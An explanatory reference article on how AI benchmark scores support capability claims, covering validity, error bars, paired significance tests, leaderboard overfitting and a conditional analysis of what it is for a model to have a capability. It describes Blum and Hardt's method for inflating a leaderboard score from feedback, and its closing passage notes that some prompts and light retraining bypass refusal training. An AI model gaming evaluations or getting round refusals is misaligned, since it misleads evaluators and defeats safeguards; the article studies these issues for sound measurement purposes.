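# Theories of evidence for AI capability: validity, significance, falsification and the measurement of general intelligence

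## What a theory of evidence for AI capability would have to supply

AI companies, government institutes and university groups test AI models by setting them tasks and scoring the results. Other people use the scores to argue about what a model can do, such as whether it can reason, whether it could take over part of a lawyer's job, or whether it is safe to release. A theory of evidence for AI capability explains when such an argument is good. Statisticians, psychologists and philosophers of science have theories about tests and evidence in general, some a century old. Since early 2024, some AI researchers have asked for a theory that fits AI models, while others doubt that the field needs one.

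### From a mathematics score to a claim about reasoning

In July 2025 several general-purpose AI models solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, under competition-like conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counts this as gold-medal performance. The models may reason at expert level, but concluding this from their marks takes several inferences, any of which could be wrong.

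A test of AI capability needs a way to mark the answers. Short answers are fairly easy to mark. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which introduced the IMO-Bench set of olympiad benchmarks, reports 98.9% accuracy for its automatic answer grader. Proofs are harder, and the paper keeps human experts as the gold standard for marking them when much depends on the verdict.

The next step is to generalize from these problems to others of the same kind. Six problems are a small sample, and a model's training data may have included problems much like them. Results can also depend on wording. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites findings that the performance of reasoning models fell by as much as 65% when testers rephrased benchmark questions. Even in the worst case, we would not expect a drop that large from a student who had understood the questions.

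A theory of evidence would also have to justify inferring reasoning from correct answers. For most of the models IMO-Bench covered in late 2025, a correct short answer did not necessarily come with correct reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) describes answer accuracy as an "underdetermined proxy" for reasoning, meaning that different processes, including memorisation, could produce the same accuracy. The ability a benchmark is said to measure can also change without any new evidence. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) gives the example of MATH, a well-known set of competition problems. Its creators wrote that it measures "problem-solving ability", but HELM, a large Stanford collection of benchmarks, files it under reasoning.

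Finally, the theory would have to define "expert". Contest entrants work on set problems with known solutions, while research mathematicians also have to choose their problems and may spend years trying to prove a conjecture that turns out to be false. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI mathematics, points out that people compare systems by pass rates, accepted proofs, completed projects and resolved problems, although these outcomes measure different things. A medal is good evidence that a system can solve contest problems, but much weaker evidence that it can do research.

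Few AI researchers spell these steps out. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that they mostly report benchmark results as if a score and a capability were the same thing.

### The basic vocabulary

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare AI systems. The score is usually the share of items the system got right. The model is tested within a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory handling and limits on time or cost. A published score therefore reflects the model and the harness together, even when the headline names only the model.

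Elicitation is the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance, through better prompts, tools, extra computation or further training. *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024), a post from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that tests models for dangerous behaviour, shows that the ranking of models can depend on the elicitation technique. Google's Gemini Ultra set the record on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, with a new way of combining its sampled answers. When testers instead let each model answer 32 times and took the majority vote, OpenAI's older GPT-4 scored higher. Days later, Microsoft narrowly beat Gemini Ultra's record with a prompting technique of its own.

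In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that weak elicitation hides abilities a model has. The network, whose earlier name was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, also warns that testers can misjudge a model by tuning their prompts too closely to the test.

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test items or close variants of them, which can inflate its score. The usual defence is to use held-out data, which testers keep out of everything used to develop the model. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a programme that uses this defence. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the programme will score models on datasets that developers cannot see, starting with quantum science, genomics and public-safety video.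 Keeping the data secret protects a test against contamination but does not establish whether the items measure what their label suggests.

A claim about capability concerns what a system can do under stated conditions, while a claim about propensity concerns what it tends to do. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024) uses the Volkswagen scandal as a warning to AI testers, and the case illustrates this difference. In 2015 American regulators found that Volkswagen cars switched to a low-pollution mode under laboratory conditions but emitted nitrogen oxides at 40 times the permitted level on the road. The laboratory tests correctly showed that the engines could run clean, but not whether they would do so in ordinary driving. With AI, the same confusion can also make a system look worse than it is, since evidence that a model could write malicious software is no evidence that it is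 inclined to.

### Five questions

Anyone who has a theory of evidence for AI capability should be able to use it to answer the following.

1. What does the claim mean? "Reasons at expert level" might describe average marks on a certain kind of problem, or an ability that lies behind the marks, or a degree of reliability on which a user could depend. A medal bears on each of these differently.
2. Which results support the claim, and how strongly? A correct answer is weak support for reasoning if memory or a lenient grader could easily have led to the same mark.
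3. When does a difference between scores exceed what chance would produce? One model may beat another because testers happened to draw questions that suited it.
4. What would refute the claim? If its defenders can blame every failure on a bad prompt, then no test result counts against it.
5. How far does the claim reach beyond the tested cases? Somebody who hires, buys or regulates an AI system cares about tasks that were not on the test.

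This list is this reference's working standard, and no standards body has adopted it. It overlaps with the questions that Apollo Research thinks a mature field should be able to answer: what precisely an evaluation measures, how much of the range of possible inputs it covers, how well its results hold up under changed conditions, whether a rerun gives the same result, whether it comes with any statistical guarantee, and how well it predicts the behaviour of future systems. Apollo Research's list has no question about refutation, but in the same post it acknowledges the underlying worry that a better prompting technique might overturn any particular negative result.

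### The calls for a science of evaluation

When Apollo Research published its post on 22 January 2024, AI companies had begun to tie safety commitments to the results of evaluations, or "evals", and future laws might do the same. A company that lost a product launch over such a result might well fight it in court, and Apollo Research thought the result would not stand up there. It cited work by Sclar and colleagues in which small changes to the prompt format moved the accuracy of some open-source models by up to 76 percentage points. It also cited a remark from the AI company Anthropic that relabelling answer options from (A) to (1) could shift a score by about five points.

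Apollo Research held up aviation as a model for evals. Early pioneers concentrated on getting aeroplanes to fly at all. Between about 1920 and 1950, the industry informally agreed on basic standards. After about 1960, statistical analysis backed the safety rules and regulators enforced them. By this comparison, evals were still at an early stage in 2024.

Commenters on *We need a science of evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubted the comparison with aeroplanes. An aeroplane has to fly safely within known limits of temperature, speed and pressure. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often want grounds for saying that no prompt or tool would let a model do a certain thing, which is much harder to establish. One commenter suggested settling for demonstrations, in which testers show one set-up where the model did it. The reply was that people will read "we ran all the evals and found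 nothing" as reassurance whatever the testers intend, so negative results would still be a problem. The commenter also thought the post lacked an emphasis on prediction, which they saw as the guiding aim of any science.

The *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024), a newsletter for evaluation researchers, supported the overall message but added comments on "culture, history, and reinventing the wheel". It objected that older fields had already done much of the work.

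Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, made the fuller case. He distinguishes performance-oriented evaluation, which reports how a system did on a test, from capability-oriented evaluation, which tries to infer the properties of the system that explain how it did. In his notation a task $M$ consists of instances $\mu$, and an ordinary benchmark score is an estimate of

$$\Psi(\pi, M) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim p_M}\left[\psi(\pi,\mu)\right]$$

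where $\psi(\pi,\mu)$ is the expected result of system $\pi$ on one instance and $p_M$ is the mix of instances from which the testers draw. The trouble sits in $p_M$. Take mazes, Burden's own running example, and imagine a system that solves every maze up to ten squares wide and no wider one. If eight in ten of the test mazes are small, it scores 80%. If three in ten are small, it scores 30%. The system is the same in both tests. "Solves mazes up to ten squares wide" is a capability-oriented report: it stays true when the mix changes, and it also predicts what will happen with the next maze.

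Burden treats prediction as the whole purpose of testing. Universities use entrance tests because they expect the marks to predict how students will do in later study, and AI testers rely on their results in the same way. They can't avoid prediction by testing everything, because the number of cases needed for a given coverage grows exponentially with the number of features that can vary. With six features and ten settings for each, a tester would need a million cases to try every combination once. The alternative is to know which features make a case difficult and to model how success depends on them. That knowledge is hard to obtain, and for something like "reasoning" nobody has a measure of difficulty as convenient as the width of a maze.

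Burden sharply criticises evals in the narrower sense, meaning tests that look for faults through benchmarks or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour). He argues that testers learn little when a red team finds nothing, and that when it does find a fault, the developer retrains the model, leaving them with what is essentially a new black box.

His remedy is to borrow from the sciences that have studied minds for a century. Psychometrics, the science of mental testing, has ways of inferring an ability from a pattern of right and wrong answers. Researchers on animal behaviour credit an animal with a higher ability only after ruling out simpler explanations. But Burden also shows how badly such methods can fail when applied to AI. In the 1990s, computer programs outscored most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a puzzle test that works as an indicator of fluid intelligence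 in people, after their designers had put a lot of human intelligence into them. And many psychometric scores only place a person relative to a stable population of other people, whereas AI models are too few and replaced too often to form such a population. So the complaint about reinvention is about half right. The older fields supply well-developed questions and many techniques, but researchers still have to find out which of the techniques work on AI.

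Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, argue that a science of evaluation needs theories that yield testable hypotheses about what researchers study, instruments that give consistent results which generalise beyond the test, and continued refinement of both. They contrast this with the habit of producing fixed benchmarks that everyone expects to be obsolete within months.

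Their best example is the thermometer. Early thermometers disagreed with one another, which led people to look for a reliable liquid, and the work of calibration in turn improved the understanding of temperature. Theory and instrument improved each other, which suggests that measurement of AI capability can begin before the theory is complete. Weidinger and colleagues would rather see that effort go into specific tasks in real settings than into "general intelligence", which they consider too vague a target. Their criteria describe a healthy field, but they do not include a rule for how far one olympiad result should raise confidence in one model.

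Official guidance has slowly moved in the same direction. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft guide to automated benchmarks in January 2026, said that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to define precisely what they want to measure before they start and to limit their later claims accordingly, but its document does not cover how to interpret results. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, although there is no agreement yet on how to do so.

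### Benchmarks as engineering tools

Not everybody thinks a theory is missing. On one view, a benchmark is a tool for people who build models. It has to be cheap and standard, and it has to show quickly whether the latest change helped. What it measures can stay vague as long as the scores track later performance or the developers' own sense of quality. Practical advice from inside the field often reflects this view. Wei's *Successful language model evals* advises benchmark makers to minimise errors in reading the model's output, write the best possible prompt for an automatic grader, and avoid tests that models will soon max out. People stopped using GLUE and SuperGLUE, two sets of language tests, because models improved so fast that large gains became hard to show.

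Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, reply to this view that anyone who reads a score as evidence of capability has already assumed a theory of what capability at the task consists of. Even a plain average treats every question as equally informative, and an evaluator who uses one phrasing of each question has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that phrasing does not matter. Jo and Wilson want evaluators to write these assumptions down, particularly since people tend to use scores for purposes far from the original one, but they do not call quick benchmarks illegitimate. A textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab also calls AI evaluation a measurement problem, "not merely an engineering one".

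The reply refutes the claim that scores can be interpreted without a theory, but it shows less about how much theory a given user needs. An engineer who compares two versions of a model on the same test, in the same harness, and keeps the better one assumes that the gain is larger than chance would produce and that it will carry over to the model's intended use. These assumptions are modest, and she will often find out within weeks if they are wrong. A company that publishes the same score as proof of expert reasoning assumes much more, and may never run the test that would reveal a mistake.

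## Error bounds and statistical significance for a fixed task

If a model answers 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly, some of that score may be due to luck in which questions the testers picked. Statisticians can calculate how many points luck could plausibly account for, and this part of a theory of evidence is largely settled. It applies to a fixed task, meaning a fixed population of questions from which testers draw at random. The model's true score is the share of that population it would answer correctly, and its observed score is an estimate of the true score.

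### Hoeffding's bound

In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published an inequality that limits the chance of a badly misleading sample. Write $s$ for the true score and $\hat{s}$ for the observed score on $n$ independently drawn items. For any margin $\varepsilon$,

$$\Pr\left(|\hat{s}-s|>\varepsilon\right)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for the margin:

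$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 items, the observed score lies within about 4.3 percentage points of the true score in at least 95% of samples. Halving this margin takes four times as many items.

The bound holds however the model works, whether it guesses or reasons, as long as testers draw each item independently of the others and the model is fixed before they draw them.

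Leaderboards put many models through the same items, which gives luck more chances to mislead. The probability that at least one of $k$ scores is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, a step that mathematicians call the union bound. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, combine it with Hoeffding's inequality for $k$ models chosen without reference to the test items:

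$$\Pr\left(\text{some score is off by more than }\varepsilon\right)\le 2k\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

For 1,000 models and 1,000 items, the margin that covers all the scores at once is about 7.3 points. For a million models on the same items it is only 9.4 points, because the margin grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of models, $k$. A test set can therefore be used to score a very large number of models, provided nobody uses the results to decide which models to submit next.

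### Learning theory and Popper

A developer cannot apply Hoeffding's bound directly to a model's score on its training data, because training picks the model that fits those data. In principle the union bound could cover every model that training might have produced, but there are usually infinitely many. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis solved this problem by counting the different patterns of labels that a class of models can fit.

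*Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory* (Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik, 2009) explains the idea with the example of telling men from women by weight, height and waist size. Each person is a point in three-dimensional space, and the classifier is a plane with the women on one side and the men on the other. If the points for four people don't all lie in one plane, some plane will classify all four correctly, whatever their sexes. Because this perfect fit is guaranteed, it is no evidence that a plane can separate men from women in general.

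A class of models "shatters" a set of points if it can fit every possible labelling of them. The VC-dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it can shatter. It is four for planes in three dimensions and three for straight lines on a flat surface. A line cannot shatter the four corners of a square, for example, because it cannot separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. Learning theory can use the error on a large enough training sample to guarantee a certain accuracy on new data from the same source, but only if the VC-dimension is finite.

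This resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's view that a scientific theory must risk refutation. Training data cannot refute a model class that can fit any labelling of them. Popper also proposed a "dimension" for theories that looks very similar to the VC-dimension, but Corfield and colleagues show that the two differ. Popper's dimension is one less than the smallest number of observations that could refute the theory. No straight line can separate three points in a row labelled plus, minus, plus, so the Popper dimension of a straight line is two, although its VC-dimension is three. Popper also tended to equate ease of refutation with having few adjustable parameters, but sine waves can separate any finite set of distinct points on a line, however labelled, by adjusting a single parameter.

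Corfield and colleagues also consider a more charitable reading, in which Popper was interested in a different activity. In learning theory, somebody receives data passively and wants to know how well a classifier will do on more data of the same kind. A Popperian scientist looks for cases that would refute her hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that a plane can separate women from men by weight, height and waist size. Having found a woman of 60 kg, 160 cm and an 80 cm waist, and a man of 70 kg, 170 cm and 90 cm, she searches for a woman of 80 kg, 180 cm and 100 cm. The three points would lie on a line with the man in the middle, so no plane could classify them all correctly. Benchmarks mostly follow the passive pattern. Severe testing, in which a claim would probably have failed if it were false, is closer to Popper's approach.

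The parallel has limited use for today's models. Buchholz and Raidl (2022), in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, object that VC-dimension describes a whole class of functions, whereas Popper cared about the simplicity of a single hypothesis. They also argue that VC-dimension is not meaningful for neural networks, partly because Zhang and colleagues found in 2017 that ordinary image-recognition networks could learn completely random labels. Such networks still do well on new images when trained on real labels, and their ability to fit random labels does not explain why.

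Held-out data avoid the difficulty. Once training has finished, the model is a single fixed function, so Hoeffding's bound applies to its score on fresh items, however flexible the model class. A held-out test can therefore reveal poor generalisation even in a network that could have memorised any training set.

### Tuning a model on repeated test results

A test set can lose its independence even if no item enters the training data. Suppose a developer tests a model, adjusts it based on the score, and tests it again on the same items. The adjusted model depends partly on those items, so Hoeffding's bound no longer applies to it.

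Blum and Hardt show how a contestant who has learned nothing about the task can use the scores of earlier submissions to score above chance. She submits many lists of random answers to yes-or-no questions whose correct answers are secret, and keeps the lists that score at least half. Her final list gives the majority answer of the kept lists on each question. The kept lists match the secret answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these slight advantages. With 4,000 secret answers and 1,000 random lists, a rough calculation gives the final list a score of about 61%, although its true score is 50%. If the same number of lists had been fixed in advance, Hoeffding's bound on the error would have been only about 3.6 points.

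This attack generally inflates the score by an amount on the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of submissions. When Blum and Hardt simulated it against the scoring method of Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning contests, the leaderboard score rose well above the score on answers the leaderboard did not use.

Their remedy, the Ladder mechanism, restricts what contestants learn. The leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. With a margin of one percentage point, the published score can improve only about a hundred times, no matter how many submissions arrive. This leaves few enough possible sequences of feedback for Blum and Hardt to apply the union bound to every model that could appear in any of them. The error of the best published score is then at most on the order of

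$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

which grows far more slowly with the number of submissions than $\sqrt{k/n}$ does. In exchange, contestants get no estimate for a submission that fails to improve. The guarantee also depends on who holds the accounts: according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts one participant controls.

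Real contests have shown much less overfitting than the theory permits. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, comparing the public ranking, which contestants could consult repeatedly, with a final ranking on data used only once. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt had suggested that developers who only check whether their latest version clearly beats the previous best are effectively running the Ladder on themselves. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives a second reason, which is that competing models resemble one another. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that worst-case overfitting is smaller when each question has many possible answers.

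Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes benchmarking as one trick: split the data, allow anything on the training part, and rank models on the test part. He sets out to explain why benchmarks led to advances despite their obvious flaws, and concludes that their main scientific use is to rank models, more than to evaluate any one of them. The replications that prompted the 2019 work on model similarity fit this conclusion. When researchers collected new test sets for old benchmarks, the models that had done better on the old set also did better on the new one, despite having had more time to adapt to the old one.

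This evidence is less reassuring for language models. Kaggle's contestants never saw the test answers, but anyone can download many language-model benchmarks with their answers, which adds the risk of contamination.

### The standard error of a score

Hoeffding's bound is cautious because it has to hold for every sample size and every true score. In practice researchers usually report a standard error, which estimates how much a score would typically vary from one random set of questions to another. Much current advice on how to do this for language models goes back to Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. For answers marked right or wrong, the standard error is

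$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\hat{s}(1-\hat{s})}{n}}$$

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell-shaped normal curve, so a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. For a score of 80% on 1,000 items, the standard error is about 1.3 points and the interval extends 2.5 points either way, compared with 4.3 under Hoeffding's bound. Bean and colleagues reviewed language-model benchmarks in 2025 and found that most report no such uncertainty.

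Two kinds of chance enter a score. Testers might have picked other questions, and the model might have answered the same questions differently, since language models usually choose their words with some randomness. Miller separates the two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s})=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}$$

Here $x$ is the model's average result on a question and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of its results when it answers question $i$ repeatedly. Asking every question several times reduces only the second term. If questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each one twice cuts the total variance by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and no amount of repetition can cut it by more than two-thirds.

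Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it samples words, to remove randomness from its answers. A model that answers a question correctly 60% of the time at normal temperature may do so every time at zero temperature, while one that is correct 40% of the time may never be. This can increase the variation between questions and shift the average score.

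The formula also goes wrong when questions come in groups. A reading test may ask a dozen questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will probably miss several of them. Miller's solution is the clustered standard error, borrowed from the social sciences. It adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group, and the term is large if their results rise and fall together. The effect of grouping varies between tests, so testers have to check how large it is. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the standard error for Anthropic's models was 0.44 by the ordinary formula and 1.34 by the clustered one. MGSM asks each of 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, and there the error nearly doubled. On RACE-H, another reading test, it grew by only a tenth.

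### Comparing two models

Suppose model A scores 78% and model B scores 74% on the same 500 items. The naive way to compare them combines their separate standard errors:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.78\times0.22}{500}+\frac{0.74\times0.26}{500}}\approx 0.027$$

The difference of 0.04 is about 1.5 times its standard error, so $z\approx1.5$. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant when $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because two equally good models would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. A's lead is therefore not significant.

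But the calculation ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions. Suppose the results break down like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| **A right** | 350 | 40 |
| **A wrong** | 20 | 90 |

The models disagree on only 60 items, and A wins 40 of those. The other 440 items tell us nothing about which is better. A paired comparison scores each item as +1 if only A got it right, −1 if only B did, and 0 otherwise. The standard error of the average is then

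$$\sqrt{\frac{60/500-0.04^2}{500}}\approx0.0154$$

which gives $z\approx2.6$ and a 95% interval from about 1 to 7 points in A's favour. A coin offers a useful check: in 60 fair tosses, a split as uneven as 40 to 20 turns up only a little more than 1% of the time.

Pairing helps here because the two models fail many of the same questions. If their successes had been unrelated, their results would have differed on about 183 items, and the paired test would have given the same $z$ of 1.5 as the naive test. Readers who have only the two published scores, without the item-by-item results, can't tell which situation applies. Miller therefore asks developers to report paired differences, with their standard errors and the correlation between the models' scores.

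He also shows how a results table can mislead, using two invented models. "Dreadnought" beats "Galleon" by 3.1 points on HumanEval (164 programming problems) and by 2.7 on MGSM, while Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH (5,000 questions). After pairing and clustering the MGSM translations, only Galleon's lead is significant, even though Dreadnought wins on more tests.

The chance of a false alarm rises as people run more significance tests. Hardt (2015) illustrates this in *The reusable holdout* with a cartoon in which scientists test jelly beans of many colours for a link with acne until one colour comes out significant. With twenty unrelated tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. If the comparison of A and B above had been one of ten, the threshold would rise to a $z$ of about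 2.8, and A's lead would no longer be significant.

Blum and Hardt applied the correction to a Kaggle contest on judging photographs, which drew 200 teams. They used thousands of private test items to compare the top submission on the public leaderboard with each of the next nine. After correction, only the submissions ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from the leader. The contest had an official winner, but the data were not enough to establish that the winning method was better than most of its closest rivals.

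Testers can calculate beforehand whether a benchmark is large enough for the difference they care about. Miller's formula for a paired comparison is

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting, $\omega^2$ is the variance across questions of the gap between the models' average results, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure the randomness in their answers to a single question. $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of times each model answers every question. The two $z$ values set the risk of a false alarm and the risk of missing a real difference. With plausible figures, no randomness in the answers and an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gap, a benchmark needs about 970 questions. At 198 questions and one noisy answer each, the smallest gap that testers could reliably detect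 is 13.2 points. Ten answers per question bring it down to 7.5.

### Small benchmarks

Few demanding benchmarks have 1,000 questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that expert-written questions are expensive, so the tests that matter most for advanced models tend to be short. An AIME mathematics contest has 15 problems, and MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, has 75 competitions. Large benchmarks often consist of small subtasks that differ too much to treat as one sample.

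The normal approximation behind the usual standard error can fail badly on small tests. If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty about the model's true score. The Wilson interval, designed for proportions in 1927, runs from 84% to 100%. A Bayesian calculation that initially treats every true score as equally likely gives almost the same range.

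Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on simulated benchmarks with known true scores. With 100 independent questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, also produced intervals that were too narrow. When questions came in groups, even intervals based on the clustered standard errors that Miller recommends contained the true score too rarely on small samples. Only a Bayesian model that represented the groups explicitly produced intervals that contained the true score as often as they should at every sample size.

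Bowyer and colleagues call the poor coverage "a fairly catastrophic failure". That seems too strong for 100 independent questions, where the interval misses about one time in thirteen instead of one in twenty, but it is fair for ten or twenty questions. Their simulations also favoured the Bayesian methods somewhat, because they drew the true scores from the same distribution that those methods assumed. When they dropped this match in further simulations, Bayesian coverage still generally did not fall below that of the normal approximation.

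The dispute with Miller is therefore narrow. Both sides want error bars, and Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions. They see no reason to risk it on short benchmarks when the Wilson interval can be computed in one line of code.

### What a non-significant result shows

A test that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect a real one. This matters most when people cite the result as reassurance, as they may with studies of whether AI could help a novice do dangerous biology.

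In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues had 153 participants with little laboratory experience attempt a series of biology tasks. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The difference was not statistically significant.

These percentages correspond to four people and five. Counts this low call for an interval designed for small samples, such as the hybrid score method, which Bowyer and colleagues mention as a better alternative to the normal approximation. With this method, the interval for the effect of AI runs from about 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better, and a 7-point improvement would have doubled the completion rate. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial would need a little over 300 people per group to have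 an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. This one had about 76 per group.

Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of the individual tasks, where more people succeeded, and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might thus have reduced the success rate by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The analysis was post hoc (not planned before the trial), so it is a better reason to run a larger trial than to conclude that AI helps.

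To support a claim of no meaningful effect, researchers have to say how large an effect would be meaningful, then obtain an interval narrow enough to exclude it. If a 50% increase in novices' success would be a serious concern, an interval that reaches 2.62 does not rule it out. If the upper end had been 1.1, the trial would have been evidence of safety for those models on those tasks, even with an estimate slightly above one.

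### The population behind the score

All of these calculations concern the population from which the testers drew their questions. Miller explicitly asks readers to suppose that the questions came at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population, which allows him to treat the score as an estimate of an underlying skill. But benchmark makers rarely draw questions at random. They write them, collect them from old exams, or keep those that current models get wrong.

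Jo and Wilson accept that a benchmark's questions can count as a sample from some implicitly defined population. But each question usually appears only in the phrasing its author chose, so the phrasings cannot count as a sample, and an ordinary error bar leaves out the effect of wording.

New items may also come from a different source. *train test split* (2025), a blog post on this problem, cites the computer scientist Ben Recht's distinction between adaptive overfitting, where a model does worse on a new sample from the same population because its developers looked at the old sample too often, and contextual overfitting, where the new data differ. The Ladder and secret test items can help with adaptive overfitting. They don't help when a model trained and tested on exam questions has to handle a client's untidy records, so inference to new tasks needs other arguments.

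Even the olympiad result fits this framework only loosely. For a model that solves five of six problems, the Wilson interval for its true success rate runs from 44% to 97%. The natural population is the set of problems the organisers might have chosen that year, which is vague but recognisable. For general capability, nobody has agreed on a population. It might contain every task people do for pay, or every task they can do, and somebody would have to decide how much weight to give tax returns relative to geometry. Burden's maze-solver scored 80% or 30% depending on the mix of mazes, and testing it on more mazes would narrow the error bars around each score without closing the gap between them. Designers of a general test have to make the same choice of mix across a much larger range of tasks.

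## What it means for a model to have a capability

A test score records what a system did, but people who cite scores usually want to know what it could do, which may be more. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, explain the difference with an invented character, Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. If he inspects them in poor light, he may misjudge many without having lost the skill. Cognitive scientists call what he does on a given occasion his performance, and the underlying capability his competence.

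A language model may have a capability and still fail a test of it because of the test conditions. When a prompt to reason step by step improves a model's results, for example, Harding and Sharadin think the prompt brings out a capability that the model already had. A definition of capability therefore has to allow for such failures.

### Success when the model tries

Harding and Sharadin suggest that AI researchers work with a simple definition: a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under some conditions, such as a particular prompt and settings. This allows a model to have a capability even if it fails under other conditions, but it also counts coincidental successes. For example, if a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model answers correctly without doing any addition.

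A model can also do well on a real test because a shortcut happens to give the right answers. BERT, an early language model from Google, did well on tests of whether one statement follows from another. McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 that simple shortcuts largely explained this, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT did worse on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

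To exclude such cases, Harding and Sharadin borrow an idea that philosophers have applied to human abilities since the early twentieth century, that anyone who would swim if she tried can swim. Their version for machines is the conditional analysis of model abilities. A model can do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which this conditional holds reliably across examples of the task: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it was directed at the task, the model succeeds.

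Harding and Sharadin call the condition in the "if" clause "trying", but only as a convenient label, so a model can meet it without having a will or intentions. They propose a two-part test. The output should change when the tester alters the input in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter. A model that is adding should give a new answer if 23 becomes 24, and the same answer if the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model instructed to output 57 fails the first part. A model instructed to output a random number between 50 and 60 might happen to produce 57, but it would fail the second part.

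These two conditions are not quite enough. A model that multiplied the numbers instead of adding them would meet both, and for 2 and 2 it would give the correct sum. Testers therefore need examples for which the rival explanations predict different answers, such as 2 and 3. Harding and Sharadin make the same point in general terms.

In practice, a tester would run many examples under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs where the model was not trying, and count how often it succeeded on the rest. She has to decide in advance how to tell whether the model was trying, or she could excuse any failure by saying it was not. If the model succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions, it has the capability.

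Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test does not suit every task. In translation, for example, almost any change to the input matters, which leaves little to use in the second part of the test. The test also cannot distinguish two capabilities that would produce the same behaviour under all conditions, as a real understanding of language and a very good grasp of word patterns might. For such cases, they look to research on the computations inside the model.

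### Further training, tools and rare successes

Suppose a model fails at a task until its developer trains it further on similar examples. Harding and Sharadin treat the retrained model as a second model, whose success does not by itself show that the first had the capability. This seems right, since a network with random weights can't yet do the many tasks it could learn with enough training. But if the extra training took very little computation compared with the original training, they accept the success as indirect evidence that the first model already had the capability. They suggest that the amount of computation could indicate how hard a capability is to elicit, but they set no limit above which training creates a capability instead of revealing it.

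Training can also hide a capability. Developers commonly train models on people's preferences between answers, partly so that the models refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that, for most capabilities, this training changes how often a model tries a task but not how likely it is to succeed when it tries. As evidence, they point out that certain prompts bypass the refusals and that a little further training easily removes them.

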